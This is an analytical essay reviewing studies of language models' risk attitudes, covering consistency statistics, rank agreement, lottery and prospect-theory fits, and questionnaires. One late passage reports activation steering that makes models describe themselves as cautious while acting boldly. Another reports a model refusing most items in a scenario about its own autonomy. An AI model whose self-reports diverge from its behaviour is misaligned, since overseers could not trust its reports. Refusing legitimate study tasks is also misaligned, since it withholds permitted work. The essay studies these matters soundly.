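Most of the figures show little variation. The clearest exception is Grok 4 in triage, where about a third of decisions fell outside the most common category even though its risk scores were similar. Gemini 3 Pro's investment decisions varied nearly as much, though Sun and colleagues don't list them among the exceptions. Dividing by the mean also makes models that give low ratings look less steady, since a spread of 5 points is 25% of an average rating of 20 but 6% of an average of 80.

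A high modal share can mean that a model reliably fits its decision to the situation, or that it makes the same decision in every situation. Suppose one model always assigns level 4 to the low-risk patient, level 3 to the moderate-risk one and level 1 to the high-risk one, while another always assigns level 2 to all three. Both have a modal share of 100%. To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare decisions between conditions as well as within them.

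Qwen3-Max may be rigid in this way in the drone task, where its ratings varied by 51.6% of their mean but its modal share was 100%. Whether it is depends on how Sun and colleagues computed the share, which they describe in two ways. According to the note under their table, they computed it over the whole task. In that case, all 90 flights fell in one category, and the model flew no more cautiously in the high-risk condition than in the low-risk one. According to their methods section, they computed it within bands of similar ratings. In that case, the category could have changed from band to band, and Qwen3-Max may have followed its varying ratings closely.

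Bands with few trials can also inflate the modal share. An agent that picks one of five categories at random has an expected modal share of 52% in a band of three trials, compared with about 20% in a very large band.

Consistency also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At a temperature near zero, a model gives almost the same reply to the same prompt every time. Sun and colleagues don't report the temperature they used. In the University of Florida's *AI with attitude?* (2026), Jing Du, who leads the research group, takes the consistency as a sign of some internal mechanism, because the models had no memory of their earlier replies. But without memory, a model receives the same input each time, and any program with little randomness would then give much the same output.

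A harder test is to change details that shouldn't matter. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered newer models a choice between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and estimated how large the sure amount had to be for each model to take it. The study repeated every choice 50 times, and also reworded the prompt, reversed the options and changed the answer format. GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed their choices in either test.

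Claude Opus 5's switching point had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens over repeats, but it moved by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or in separate prompts. Repeating a single prompt would therefore have made Opus 5's risk attitude look much better defined than it was. The paper describes Opus 5 as the more stable model, but the figures measure variation, so it was the least stable of the four.

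### Rank order across the three tasks

Sun and colleagues rank the models in each task by the area under the curve, from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (6).

| Model | Triage | Investment | Drone | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Qwen3-Max | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
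| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 |

Five models keep the same order relative to one another in all three tasks. Grok 4 is the most aggressive in the drone task but the most cautious in the other two, so every other model's rank shifts by one place.

Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. To compute it for n models and m tasks, add up each model's ranks (the last column of the table), square the difference between each total and the average total, and sum the squares to get S. Then

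W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

Sun and colleagues report a W of 1.00 (p = 0.017) after leaving out Grok 4. With all six models, S is 97.5 and W is 0.62, and the usual chi-squared approximation gives a p-value of about 0.10. These values of S and W, and the probabilities below, follow from the rank table and are not in the paper. Three random rankings, one per task, would give an average W of 0.33, so 0.62 is only moderate agreement.

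Dropping the worst-fitting model makes almost any set of rankings look more consistent, so the figure of 1.00 is not a fair summary. Even so, chance is a poor explanation for the pattern. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, so if the ranks were random, a given five would keep the same order in all three tasks with a probability of 1/120 × 1/120, or 1 in 14,400. Any of the six models could be the one dropped, so the probability of perfect agreement after dropping one is at most 6/14,400, or about 0.0004. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence against chance because the pattern it tests was chosen after seeing the results. But the triage and investment rankings also match exactly for all six models, and two random rankings would do that only once in 720 times.

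The agreement also suggests that the gaps between the five models are larger than the measurement error, which is useful because Sun and colleagues don't give intervals for the areas. If noise were large enough that two neighbouring models came out in the right order only 70% of the time, all 12 comparisons (four neighbouring pairs in each of three tasks) would come out right only about 1% of the time.

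Sun and colleagues conclude that measuring a model's attitude in one domain tells an operator something about its attitude in others. On average that seems right for these models. But an operator who wanted a cautious drone pilot and relied on the triage ranking would have chosen Grok 4, the most aggressive pilot of the six. One exception in six is compatible with a true rate from 0.4% to 64%, so it is unclear how often this would happen with other models. Ranks are also relative, so a model can remain the second most cautious in every task even if all six become too aggressive for the job.

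Grok 4's reversal may be due more to the drone task than to the model. Only that task collects the rating afterwards, and its strategy index may measure route-finding. A version of the task without these flaws would show whether the reversal is real.

If the order of the other five models isn't due to chance, it reflects something about the models, but not necessarily their attitude to risk. A model that tends to give high danger ratings looks more aggressive on this measure, and if it does so in every task, it will keep its place in every ranking. Sun and colleagues argue that task-specific heuristics can't explain the stability, but this doesn't rule out a rating habit that applies across tasks.

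The public data allow a partial check. In each task, the models completed 100 trials with randomly drawn conditions, so one can rank them by their average decision alone, without the ratings. If this ranking matches the one based on the areas, rating habits probably don't explain the order, though the models could still differ in how much danger they see. If the order changes, the ratings contributed a good deal to the published ranking.

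The ranking of models by risk sensitivity (the slope) did change between tasks. Sun and colleagues infer that sensitivity depends on the task as well as the model, for example on how far apart the decision thresholds are. That may be true, but slopes are much harder to estimate than areas. Noisy ratings flatten them, and perfectly separated decisions make them meaninglessly large, so the ranking could change between tasks even if each model's real sensitivity stayed the same. One would have to rule this out before concluding that bias, unlike sensitivity, is a property of the model.

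### Temperament or decision rule

A stable pattern of choices can also come from following a rule. Mikaelson and colleagues argue that recent models are stable largely because they calculate each option's expected value and pick the higher one. Among OpenAI's full-size models, GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens in the token gamble, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The gamble's expected value is 10, but a switching point of 9.5 counts as risk-neutral here, because a model that gambles rather than take 9 tokens, but takes 10, switches between the two. The models' answers also became more stable over the same generations. A calculation gives the same result however the question is worded, so greater reliance on calculation may explain both the added stability and the move toward risk neutrality.

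Two other findings fit this explanation. Early models were closer to risk-neutral when the prompt let them reason first or showed all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier. Mikaelson and colleagues also had two other language models classify the explanations that older and newer models gave for their choices. Most of the older models had also worked out the expected value, but they more often chose against it because of details in the scenario. Among choices that did follow expected value, the share of explanations that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its choice.

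Cautious rules can be just as stable. In scenarios where a low outcome would close a bridge or get a bank seized, risk-averse choices barely changed when Mikaelson and colleagues altered the prompt. These choices changed several times as much in scenarios where a low outcome only meant less of something, such as fewer trips. When a threshold was at stake, the models could apply one clear rule (don't cross it) every time.

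The distinction matters for prediction because a rule carries over only to situations where the model treats it as applicable. In the token gamble, Kimi K3 was close to risk-neutral when choosing for itself, with a switching point of 9.60, but it switched at 7.76, the lowest of the nine models, when choosing for a person. Claude Sonnet 5 was more risk-averse than Claude Opus 5 in gambles over dollars but less risk-averse in gambles over tokens. Reversals like Grok 4's may therefore be fairly common.

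It's less clear that expected-value calculation explains Sun and colleagues' results. Their tasks don't give odds, so a model would have to invent probabilities and payoffs before it could calculate expected values.

### Models and people

Sun and colleagues plot the six models against the 100 people and conclude that the models occupy a narrow band near the human average. They report no standard deviations or significance test for this comparison, and the plot is misleading because a sample of 100 almost always spans a wider range than a sample of six. If both samples came from the same normal distribution, the six models would span 2.5 standard deviations on average and the 100 people would span 5.0, so the models would cover only about half of the human range even though they varied as much as people do. Six draws span less than 1.25 standard deviations about 5% of the time, so the models'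 band would be surprising only if it were narrower than roughly a quarter of the human range.

Measurement error widens the human range further. The models completed 100 trials of each task, whereas people had at most 15 minutes per task. Sun and colleagues don't report how many trials each person finished, but a drone flight can take up to 100 moves, so people probably finished few.

For example, suppose that people and models have the same true spread, with areas that have a standard deviation of 0.3. Suppose also that a model's area has a random error of 0.1 after 100 trials. Such errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so a person who finished six flights would have an error of about 0.4. The observed standard deviations would be

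models: √(0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.32
people: √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.50

Multiplying by 2.5 and 5.0 gives average ranges of 0.8 for the models and 2.5 for the people. People would appear to span about three times the range of the models even if the two groups were equally varied.

A fairer comparison would draw six people at random from the data, reduce each model's trials to the number those people completed, and compare the range among the people with the range among the models. Repeating this several thousand times would show how often six people have a range as narrow as that of the six models.

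People's answers to questions about risk are noisy even without time pressure. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Nandi, 2026) cites a US panel in which 41% of households gave a different answer about their risk tolerance two years later. In a laboratory retest after six months, a third of people changed their answer by two or more points on a 0–10 scale. Some of them had presumably changed their attitude, but a study that measures each person once can't separate lasting differences between people from this variation.

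The people may also have differed from the models in ways that have little to do with risk. They had about five minutes of training, and Sun and colleagues don't describe them as clinicians or investors. Someone who has just learned the triage scale may misunderstand level 3, while all six models were probably trained on a lot of text about the scale. People used a graphical interface, while the models received text. The drone conditions, as described, also differed, since urgency varied for the people but isn't listed as a factor for the models.

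So the models may vary less than people, but these data don't show it. In July, Sun and colleagues wrote that the models collapse into a tight band, but in October the University of Florida quoted Du as saying that the group had found variation among models as big as that among people. The October article is about a follow-up study, which may include more models, and a larger sample would span a wider range even if the underlying variation were the same. Twenty draws from a normal distribution span 3.7 standard deviations on average, compared with 2.5 for six.

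A model's default attitude to risk matters most when nobody has told it how much risk is acceptable. Nandi gave seven models the profiles of 800 real households and changed only the stated risk tolerance. This moved the recommended share of stocks by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, compared with 0.6 to 4.2 points when the same prompt was repeated. If anything, the models relied too heavily on a single unreliable answer about risk tolerance. These results weaken Sun and colleagues' concern that the narrow band of model attitudes is a problem for personalised advice because no model would match much of the range of human attitudes. A model can act on the attitude it is given as well as its default.

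### Whether alignment training causes the narrowness

Alignment training makes a model more helpful and less harmful, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Sun and colleagues suggest that this process averages many people's preferences and so pushes models towards a consensus attitude to risk.

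All six models had already gone through such training, so the study has no models without it for comparison. If 60% of raters prefer a cautious answer and 40% a bold one, training for the highest score pushes a model towards the cautious answer nearly every time. The proposed mechanism would therefore explain why a single model doesn't reproduce the variety of its raters, but not why six companies, each with its own raters and instructions, would end up with similar models. In the October article, Du draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that models end up with different personalities because each company tunes its own differently.

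Testing the claim would require measuring the same models before and after alignment training. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compares pre-trained, instruction-tuned and feedback-trained models in this way, and notes that post-training can either weaken or strengthen existing tendencies. Du also reports significant differences between models before and after training with human feedback, but the University of Florida article gives no figures.

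However, training can shift models without making them more alike, so a difference between the two stages isn't enough to support the claim of Sun and colleagues. If three models' areas fell from 2.4, 3.0 and 3.6 before training to 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 afterwards, the models would all be more cautious but as varied as before. Only a narrower spread, such as 2.6, 2.7 and 2.8, would support the claim.

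Other parts of training could also make models more alike. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares how reasoning models and conversational models make risky choices. The reasoning models chose more rationally and were little affected by the order of the options or by framing as gains or losses. The conversational models were sensitive to both. Paired comparisons of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is a key factor in this difference. If several companies train their models to do mathematics well, the models may handle risky choices similarly even if their human raters had different preferences. Companies also train on much of the same text, which could have a similar effect before alignment training begins.

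### Whether attitude is independent of capability

Sun and colleagues describe capability and risk attitude as orthogonal, meaning that you can't predict one from the other. Their argument is that models with similar benchmark results have different risk attitudes. This shows that capability doesn't fully determine risk attitude, which is a much weaker claim. The two could still be correlated, just as height and weight are correlated even though people of the same height differ in weight.

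They report neither benchmark scores nor a correlation, and with six models a correlation would be nearly uninformative. A correlation of exactly zero, for example, would have a 95% interval from about −0.81 to 0.81. All six were also flagship models of similar strength, which makes any relationship with strength hard to detect.

Studies that compare a wider range of models mostly find that capability makes a difference. Mikaelson and colleagues found that the newer model made fewer choices against expected value than its predecessor in six of seven families, and that larger OpenAI models were more stable than smaller ones of the same generation. Bini, Cong and colleagues found that as models became larger or more advanced, their answers to questions about preferences became more human-like, while their answers to questions about beliefs often became rational. The two studies disagree about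 the direction of the change, because following expected value is risk-neutral and people tend to be risk-averse.

However, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that neither a model's size nor its family predicted how readily it hands a decision to a person. Claude Opus 5, one of the most capable models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested, was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios, in most of which the other models were close to neutral. Greater capability therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more risk-neutral. Most plausibly, capability affects how a model handles risky choices, especially when it can calculate the answer, but equally capable models can still differ widely because of their developers' training decisions.

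### Newer models and replications

Mikaelson and colleagues published their main comparison less than four months later, and none of the six models is among the nine it covers. The published ranks therefore describe models that many operators have already replaced, and their successors may behave quite differently. For instance, in the token gamble and the realistic scenarios, context shifted Claude Sonnet 4's switching point in 11 conditions but never shifted Claude Sonnet 5's.

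Weak evidence suggests that the differences between companies persist from one model generation to the next. In gambles with an expected value of $10 million, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted sure amounts up to 24% below the expected value, Gemini 3.8 Flash about 15% below and GPT-5.6 about 8% below. Their predecessors ranked in the same order in all three tasks of Sun and colleagues. But three models would match that order by chance one time in six, and all three newer models were risk-neutral in the basic token gamble.

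Anyone who repeats the study with the latest models may also have to deal with refusals. Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of their analysis because it refused so often. In a scenario about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when the sure option came first. A curve fitted only to the trials it answered would be based on an unrepresentative sample.

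As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication or reanalysis of the July study. The follow-up by largely the same group, *Benchmarking Risk Attitudes of Large Language Models*, is due at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December. According to the University of Florida, it again finds that models that take more risk in one task tend to do so in others. The group also asked human experts to rank the models by how risky their anonymized decision logs looked, and found a significant gap in how people perceived the risk.

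Sun and colleagues compare the models' stability across tasks to that of human personality, but they don't report how stable their human participants were. Calculating this from the existing data would be one of the most useful reanalyses. All 100 people completed all three tasks, so anyone with the data can rank them in each task and compute the same W. The result would need a correction for the small number of trials per person, since noise makes people's ranks look less stable than they are.

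## Whether lotteries and questionnaires give the same answer

Five of Sun and colleagues' six models kept the same order of caution in three tasks, but all three rankings came from the same method. If each model has one attitude to risk, a different method should rank the models in a similar order, even if it measures risk attitude in different units. Psychologists call this agreement between methods convergent validity.

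The main alternatives are lotteries, in which the agent chooses between gambles with stated odds, and questionnaires, in which it rates how willing it is to take various risks.

### Weak agreement in people

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, had 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin complete 39 measures of risk-taking. These were 22 questionnaire scales, nine measures from behavioural tasks (such as choosing between lotteries or pumping a virtual balloon that may burst), and eight reports of how often people did risky things like smoking or gambling. The table gives the average correlation between two measures of each kind.

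| | Questionnaires | Behavioural tasks | Risky activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Behavioural tasks | | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Risky activities | | | 0.18 |

The questionnaires agreed with one another more than the tasks did, but their correlation of 0.20 is still weak. People's average ranks across the nine behavioural measures had almost the same spread as random ranks would. The questionnaires did yield a general factor, which extended to real risky activities. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that this factor had a retest reliability of 0.85 over six months. Ralph Hertwig, one of Frey's co-authors, said in a press release carried by the German science news service idw that the behavioural tasks don't seem to assess risk preference across situations.

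A larger analysis also found only a weak correlation between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covered 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. The average correlation was 0.41 among questionnaires about willingness to take risks, 0.20 among behavioural tasks, and about 0.1 or less between the two types.

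Noise could explain part of the gap. The correlation between two noisy measures of the same trait can be at most √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their reliabilities (the shares of their variance that aren't random error). Bagaïni and colleagues estimate average reliabilities of 0.61 for questionnaires and 0.25 for behavioural tasks, so the maximum is 0.39. An observed correlation of 0.1 would then be about 0.26 without noise, still far below the 1 expected if both measured the same trait. They also found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed.

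Language models allow a cleaner test than people do, because a researcher can repeat a task hundreds of times and average away most of the noise. If two instruments still rank the models differently, noise is unlikely to be the reason. Such a disagreement would not be unique to language models, though, since these instruments also disagree when used on people.

### How a lottery test works

Suppose an agent can choose between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so an agent that takes the $40 looks risk-averse. One choice reveals little, so the researcher offers many pairs with different amounts and odds, then looks for the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable.

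The usual model is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Unlike expected utility theory, it treats gains and losses differently and lets the agent distort the odds. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, use these standard formulas:

v(x) = x^σ for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^σ for losses

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

The value of a simple gamble is the sum of v(x) · w(p) over its outcomes, where v(x) is the value of outcome x and w(p) is the weight given to its probability p. The parameter σ sets the curvature of v. When σ is below 1, each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. Loss aversion, λ, is how much more a loss counts than an equal gain. The parameter γ controls probability weighting, and when γ is 1, the weights equal the probabilities.

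Wang, Lin and colleagues use human values of σ = 0.67, λ = 2.63 and γ = 0.685 for comparison. An agent with these values treats a 5% chance as if it were 11% and a 95% chance as if it were 85%. It would accept a 50% chance of losing $10 only if it had a 50% chance of winning at least $42.

Real choices also vary from one occasion to the next, so the model needs a parameter for choice noise:

P(safe option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · [u(safe) − u(risky)]))

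Here u is the value of each option. For an agent with σ = 0.5 and undistorted odds, the certain $40 has a value of 6.32 and the gamble 5.00. The agent takes the $40 only 53% of the time with β = 0.1, 79% of the time with β = 1, and almost always with β = 10. β is the lottery counterpart of risk sensitivity because it measures how strongly choices respond to a difference in value between the options.

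Leaving out the noise parameter β can make an erratic model look risk-averse. Wang, Lin and colleagues' choice formula has no such parameter, which amounts to fixing β at 1. If a model chooses erratically, the formula can fit its choices only by making the two options nearly equal in value. A small σ does this by bringing all the values closer together, but it would also be read as risk aversion.

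*Mind the (DH) Gap!* estimates the noise parameter β, but had to leave the loss-aversion parameter λ out of its model to do so. When every outcome is a loss, λ and β both multiply the value of both options. An agent with λ = 2 and β = 1 therefore makes the same choices as one with λ = 1 and β = 2, and adding more such lotteries cannot distinguish the two. The study instead uses one β for gains and another for losses, and treats their ratio as a rough sign of loss aversion.

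### Models that don't fit the formula

Any set of choices produces some values of σ, λ and γ, even if the formula describes those choices badly. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore checked the fit before interpreting the values. They had seven models choose repeatedly in three series of lotteries, two designed to reveal curvature and probability weighting and one to reveal loss aversion. They measured fit by the average error, which is the gap between the predicted and actual share of safe choices, and by pseudo-R², which is the improvement over random guessing.

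| Model | Average error | Pseudo-R² | σ | λ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.047 | 0.116 | 0.429 | 0.010 | 3.645 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.115 | 0.206 | 0.447 | 4.000 | 2.888 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.134 | 0.225 | 0.495 | 1.499 | 0.814 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.155 | 0.132 | 0.534 | 0.570 | 0.577 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.161 | 0.225 | 0.598 | 1.213 | 0.867 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.257 | 0.067 | 0.503 | 1.909 | 0.896 |
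| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.332 | 0.092 | 0.585 | 0.010 | 0.753 |

The study counts a fit as unreliable if the average error is above 0.20 or the pseudo-R² is below 0.10. The fits for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B missed both thresholds. The error is better evidence of a poor fit, because pseudo-R² can also be low when choices are noisy but the formula describes them perfectly. If a model took the safe option in 70% of trials on every lottery and the formula predicted exactly 70%, the pseudo-R² would be only 0.12.

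A model can also pass with implausible parameter values. Qwen2.5 7B passed, but its λ implies that a $100 loss weighs only about as much as a gain of a fifth of a cent, and its γ implies that it treats an even chance as a 13% chance. Wang, Lin and colleagues describe its λ as an unusual boundary value, and GPT-5-mini's λ of exactly 4.000 looks like another.

They also describe the models with reliable fits as slightly less risk-averse than people, but by their own formula the models are more risk-averse. A lower σ bends the curve more sharply, which means more risk aversion. If the odds are not distorted, a 50% chance of $100 is worth about $36 to an agent with the human σ of 0.67 and $25 to one with a σ of 0.5. The prompts also told GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values, which they would probably do otherwise, so their parameters describe how they behave under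 that restriction.

A further experiment replaced the numerical odds with phrases such as "highly likely". To match each phrase to a number, the researchers found the probability that a model chose over the phrase half the time. They then repeated the lotteries with phrases matched as closely as possible to the original odds. The models' choices became less consistent and their fitted parameters changed. Clinical notes and market reports contain many such phrases, so there is reason to doubt that a σ from numerical lotteries will apply to them.

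*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* tried a wider range of formulas, including prospect theory and several standard utility functions, on six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best function for each model predicted 94% of new choices for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but only 60% for a version of Llama trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Guessing would get 50%, but always predicting the model's more common choice could get much more, so even the 94% should be compared with that baseline. Different functions fitted different models best, so their parameters can't be compared directly. One could instead use each fitted function to calculate the model's certainty equivalent for the same gamble (the sure amount it values equally) and compare those amounts in dollars.

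### The same gamble as odds and as a history

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* comes close to testing whether different lottery formats give the same answer. It gave three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people in the United States. The prompt either stated the odds, such as a 70% chance of $100, or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble. The models answered each version ten times.

With stated odds, the frontier reasoning models chose much like an agent that always maximises expected payoff. With histories, all the frontier models moved away from that agent's choices and towards the human choices. The shift was moderate for reasoning models and large for conversational ones. A conversational model's lottery result therefore depends on how the same gamble is presented.

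Part of this shift may be legitimate. In 20 draws, a gamble with a 70% chance of winning will often show 60% or 80% wins, so an agent that trusted the history would sometimes be right to choose differently. The standard error of the observed win rate is about 10 percentage points with 20 draws and under 5 with 100.

The result matters for Sun and colleagues' investment task, in which the model receives 60 past values and no odds. A lottery test with stated odds could give a different answer because it presents the risk differently, even if the model's risk attitude were the same in both tasks.

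The comparison with people is harder to interpret. None of the main commercial models correlated above 0.42 with the human choices. But the human choices correlated at only 0.14 with those of the payoff-maximising agent, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people choose differently from that agent. Three pairs of such gambles can't show how human-like a model's risk attitude is in general.

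### Cautious bids in the St. Petersburg game

A cautious answer in one gamble may not even predict the answer in a slightly altered version. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance of stopping at toss n is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is 2ⁿ dollars, so each toss on which the game could end adds $1 to the expected payoff. The expected payoff is therefore infinite, but people offer only small sums to play.

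Most of the models did too. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 gave a finite bid, and the median was $10. That looks like human caution. But when Huang and colleagues limited the game to 20 tosses, 26 models bid in line with its expected payoff of $21. (Twenty tosses add $20, and the last dollar presumably comes from a prize for 20 tails in a row.)

People tend to offer less for the shortened game, if they change their offer at all, because the largest prizes are gone. The shortened game never pays more than the original and sometimes pays less, so nobody who prefers more money to less should offer more for it. Given the median of $10, at least 11 models must have done so. No single attitude to risk explains both bids. More likely, the models calculated the expected payoff when it was finite and gave a modest number when it wasn't, perhaps because texts about this famous paradox usually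 mention small bids.

Another version offered the models $10,000 and 100 games at a fixed price. About half of them bid $100 per game, which would use the full $10,000. By a rough calculation, a player who did this would lose more than half of the money over 90% of the time.

Adding "Imagine you are a human" to the prompt made some answers more human-like, but 73 of 112 response patterns stayed in the same category. Huang and colleagues based their idea of a human response on earlier research rather than on people's answers to the same prompts. Most models ran with their reasoning mode off and had to reply with a single number, so a model allowed to reason before answering might be more consistent.

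### What questionnaires ask of a model

DOSPERT, Weber and colleagues' scale of risky activities, is one of the most common questionnaires for both people and language models. In *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate how likely they were to do each of the scale's 50 activities, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). Total scores ranged from 38.4% of the maximum for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61.2% for Llama 3.2 3B. For the six models that took the test five times, the standard deviation was at most 2.2 points.

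Stable answers aren't necessarily informative. A language model can't smoke a pack of cigarettes a day or share a flat with a stranger, so it has to answer as an imagined person would, or give the answer that seems most proper. On the ten ethical items, such as shoplifting and cheating on an exam, five of the 12 models had the lowest possible score and the rest were close to it. These scores reflect disapproval of cheating, but they don't distinguish a cautious investor or pilot from a bold one.

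A questionnaire can also overstate a model's willingness to take risks. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* used the Grable & Lytton scale, 13 questions that financial planners ask clients. One question offers a choice between $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000, and scores these answers from 1 to 4. Their expected values are $1,000, $2,500, $2,500 and $5,000. A risk-neutral model would choose the last option because it has the highest expected value, and would get the top score for risk-taking on this question, whereas a lottery test would correctly classify the model as risk-neutral.

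All six models scored between 22.7 and 27.8 on this scale, which counts as "average", although different utility functions fitted their lottery choices. The study treats the lotteries as the finer-grained measure, which may be right, but the two measures could also disagree. Nobody can tell which is true without comparable lottery figures.

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng found better agreement in *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024). They asked 30 models, all from mid-2024 or earlier, whether they were risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, and then how much of $10 they would put into an investment with an even chance of doubling or being lost. Models that gave more risk-loving answers to the first question invested more, and this held when the stakes were 10 or 50 times larger. Both questions were short, hypothetical and close in subject, so a model could easily infer that a self-declared risk-lover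 should invest more.

### When self-description and behaviour come apart

Broader questionnaires do worse. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models two questionnaires, one on the Big Five personality traits and one on self-regulation. They then tested the models on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. The risk-taking test was the Columbia Card Task, in which the player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, earning money for good cards and losing it for bad ones.

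Only about 24% of the associations between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the same direction as in people, and chance would give 50%. Larger models did somewhat better, with 68% in the human direction for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, though only the Qwen3 235B result was clearly above chance.

Each model-by-model figure comes from a regression that used only the variation between that model's own runs, which differed in system prompt, temperature and random seed. A model that always called itself careful and always turned over three cards would therefore show no association. These regressions don't test whether models that describe themselves as careful turn over fewer cards than models that don't.

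The persona experiment avoids this problem. Telling the models to adopt a self-controlled personality clearly raised their self-regulation scores but had no reliable effect on how many cards they turned over.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, looked inside four small open models for the cause of disagreements between questionnaires and tasks. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and OLMo families. A questionnaire and a task use different prompts, so a disagreement between them might only reflect the prompts. They therefore used activation steering, the method that Kumaran and colleagues applied to confidence. They added the same pattern, called a direction, to a model's internal activity while it filled in a questionnaire and, separately, while it performed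 a task. If the same disposition influences a model's questionnaire answers and its behavior in the task, the direction should shift both.

The directions came from three kinds of sources. Some came from contrasting descriptions of people, such as thrill-seekers, or from Big Five profiles that never mention risk. Others came from the model's own decisions in a task, by contrasting situations in which it took more risk with those in which it took less. The rest came from direct instructions, such as an order to flip as many cards as possible. The tasks were the card task and the virtual balloon, and the questionnaires were DOSPERT and a Big Five inventory. An effect counted only if it clearly exceeded the effect of random directions.

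| Source of the direction | Shifted self-report | Shifted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Trait descriptions | 31 of 40 cases | 0 of 40 |
| The model's own choices | weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 |
| Task instructions | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |

The trait directions thus made the models describe themselves as bolder without making them act more boldly, even at higher strengths. The directions built from task instructions seemed to do both, but only 32% of their effect on behaviour remained after Kocielnik and colleagues removed surface features, mainly a tendency to pick larger quantities.

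The own-choice directions worked very well on the task they came from, but only 7% of the effect carried over to the other task. So the two behavioural tasks had little in common inside these models, as in people.

The researchers could also make a model describe itself as cautious while acting boldly, or the reverse, by combining a direction for self-report with an opposing direction for behaviour. This worked in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. A cautious questionnaire result is therefore weak evidence of cautious behaviour, at least if someone could have tampered with the model.

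Steering shows that self-report and behaviour can move separately inside one model. They may still be related across models, since a company's training may push both in the same direction. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* provides some evidence that training does this. It trained models to make lottery choices that followed a given utility function. The version with the most risk-seeking function reported the greatest willingness to take financial risks on DOSPERT and rated risky activities as less risky than the other versions did.

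That last detail matters for the belief-to-decision method. If training a model to be bolder also lowered its danger ratings, the model could act more boldly in every situation while its curve moved much less.

### What would count as agreement

The three methods use different units, so agreement means ranking the models similarly. A low certainty equivalent in the lotteries should go with a low area under the belief-to-decision curve, since both indicate caution, and a high β should go with a steep slope. Each lottery measure should also correlate more strongly with its counterpart than with the other curve measure. If certainty equivalents predicted the slope as well as they predicted the area, both methods might only be reflecting the models' general ability.

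A simple questionnaire score is a poor match for the lottery measures because it mixes how risky an activity seems with how the respondent reacts to the risk. Weber and colleagues' version, which also asks about perceived risk and expected benefit, is much closer. If their regression were fitted to each model's answers, the coefficient on perceived risk would correspond to risk sensitivity. The average predicted willingness across the risk scale, with expected benefit held fixed, would correspond to risk attitude bias.

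Questionnaires and danger ratings can also agree because a model habitually writes high numbers. The habit raises its questionnaire score, because the model rates itself as likely to do risky things, and it raises the model's area when it affects the danger ratings. Both measures would then make the model look bold even if it isn't. Reversing half of the questionnaire items, so that a high number means caution, would expose the habit. Lottery choices are a more independent check because they don't involve a rating scale.

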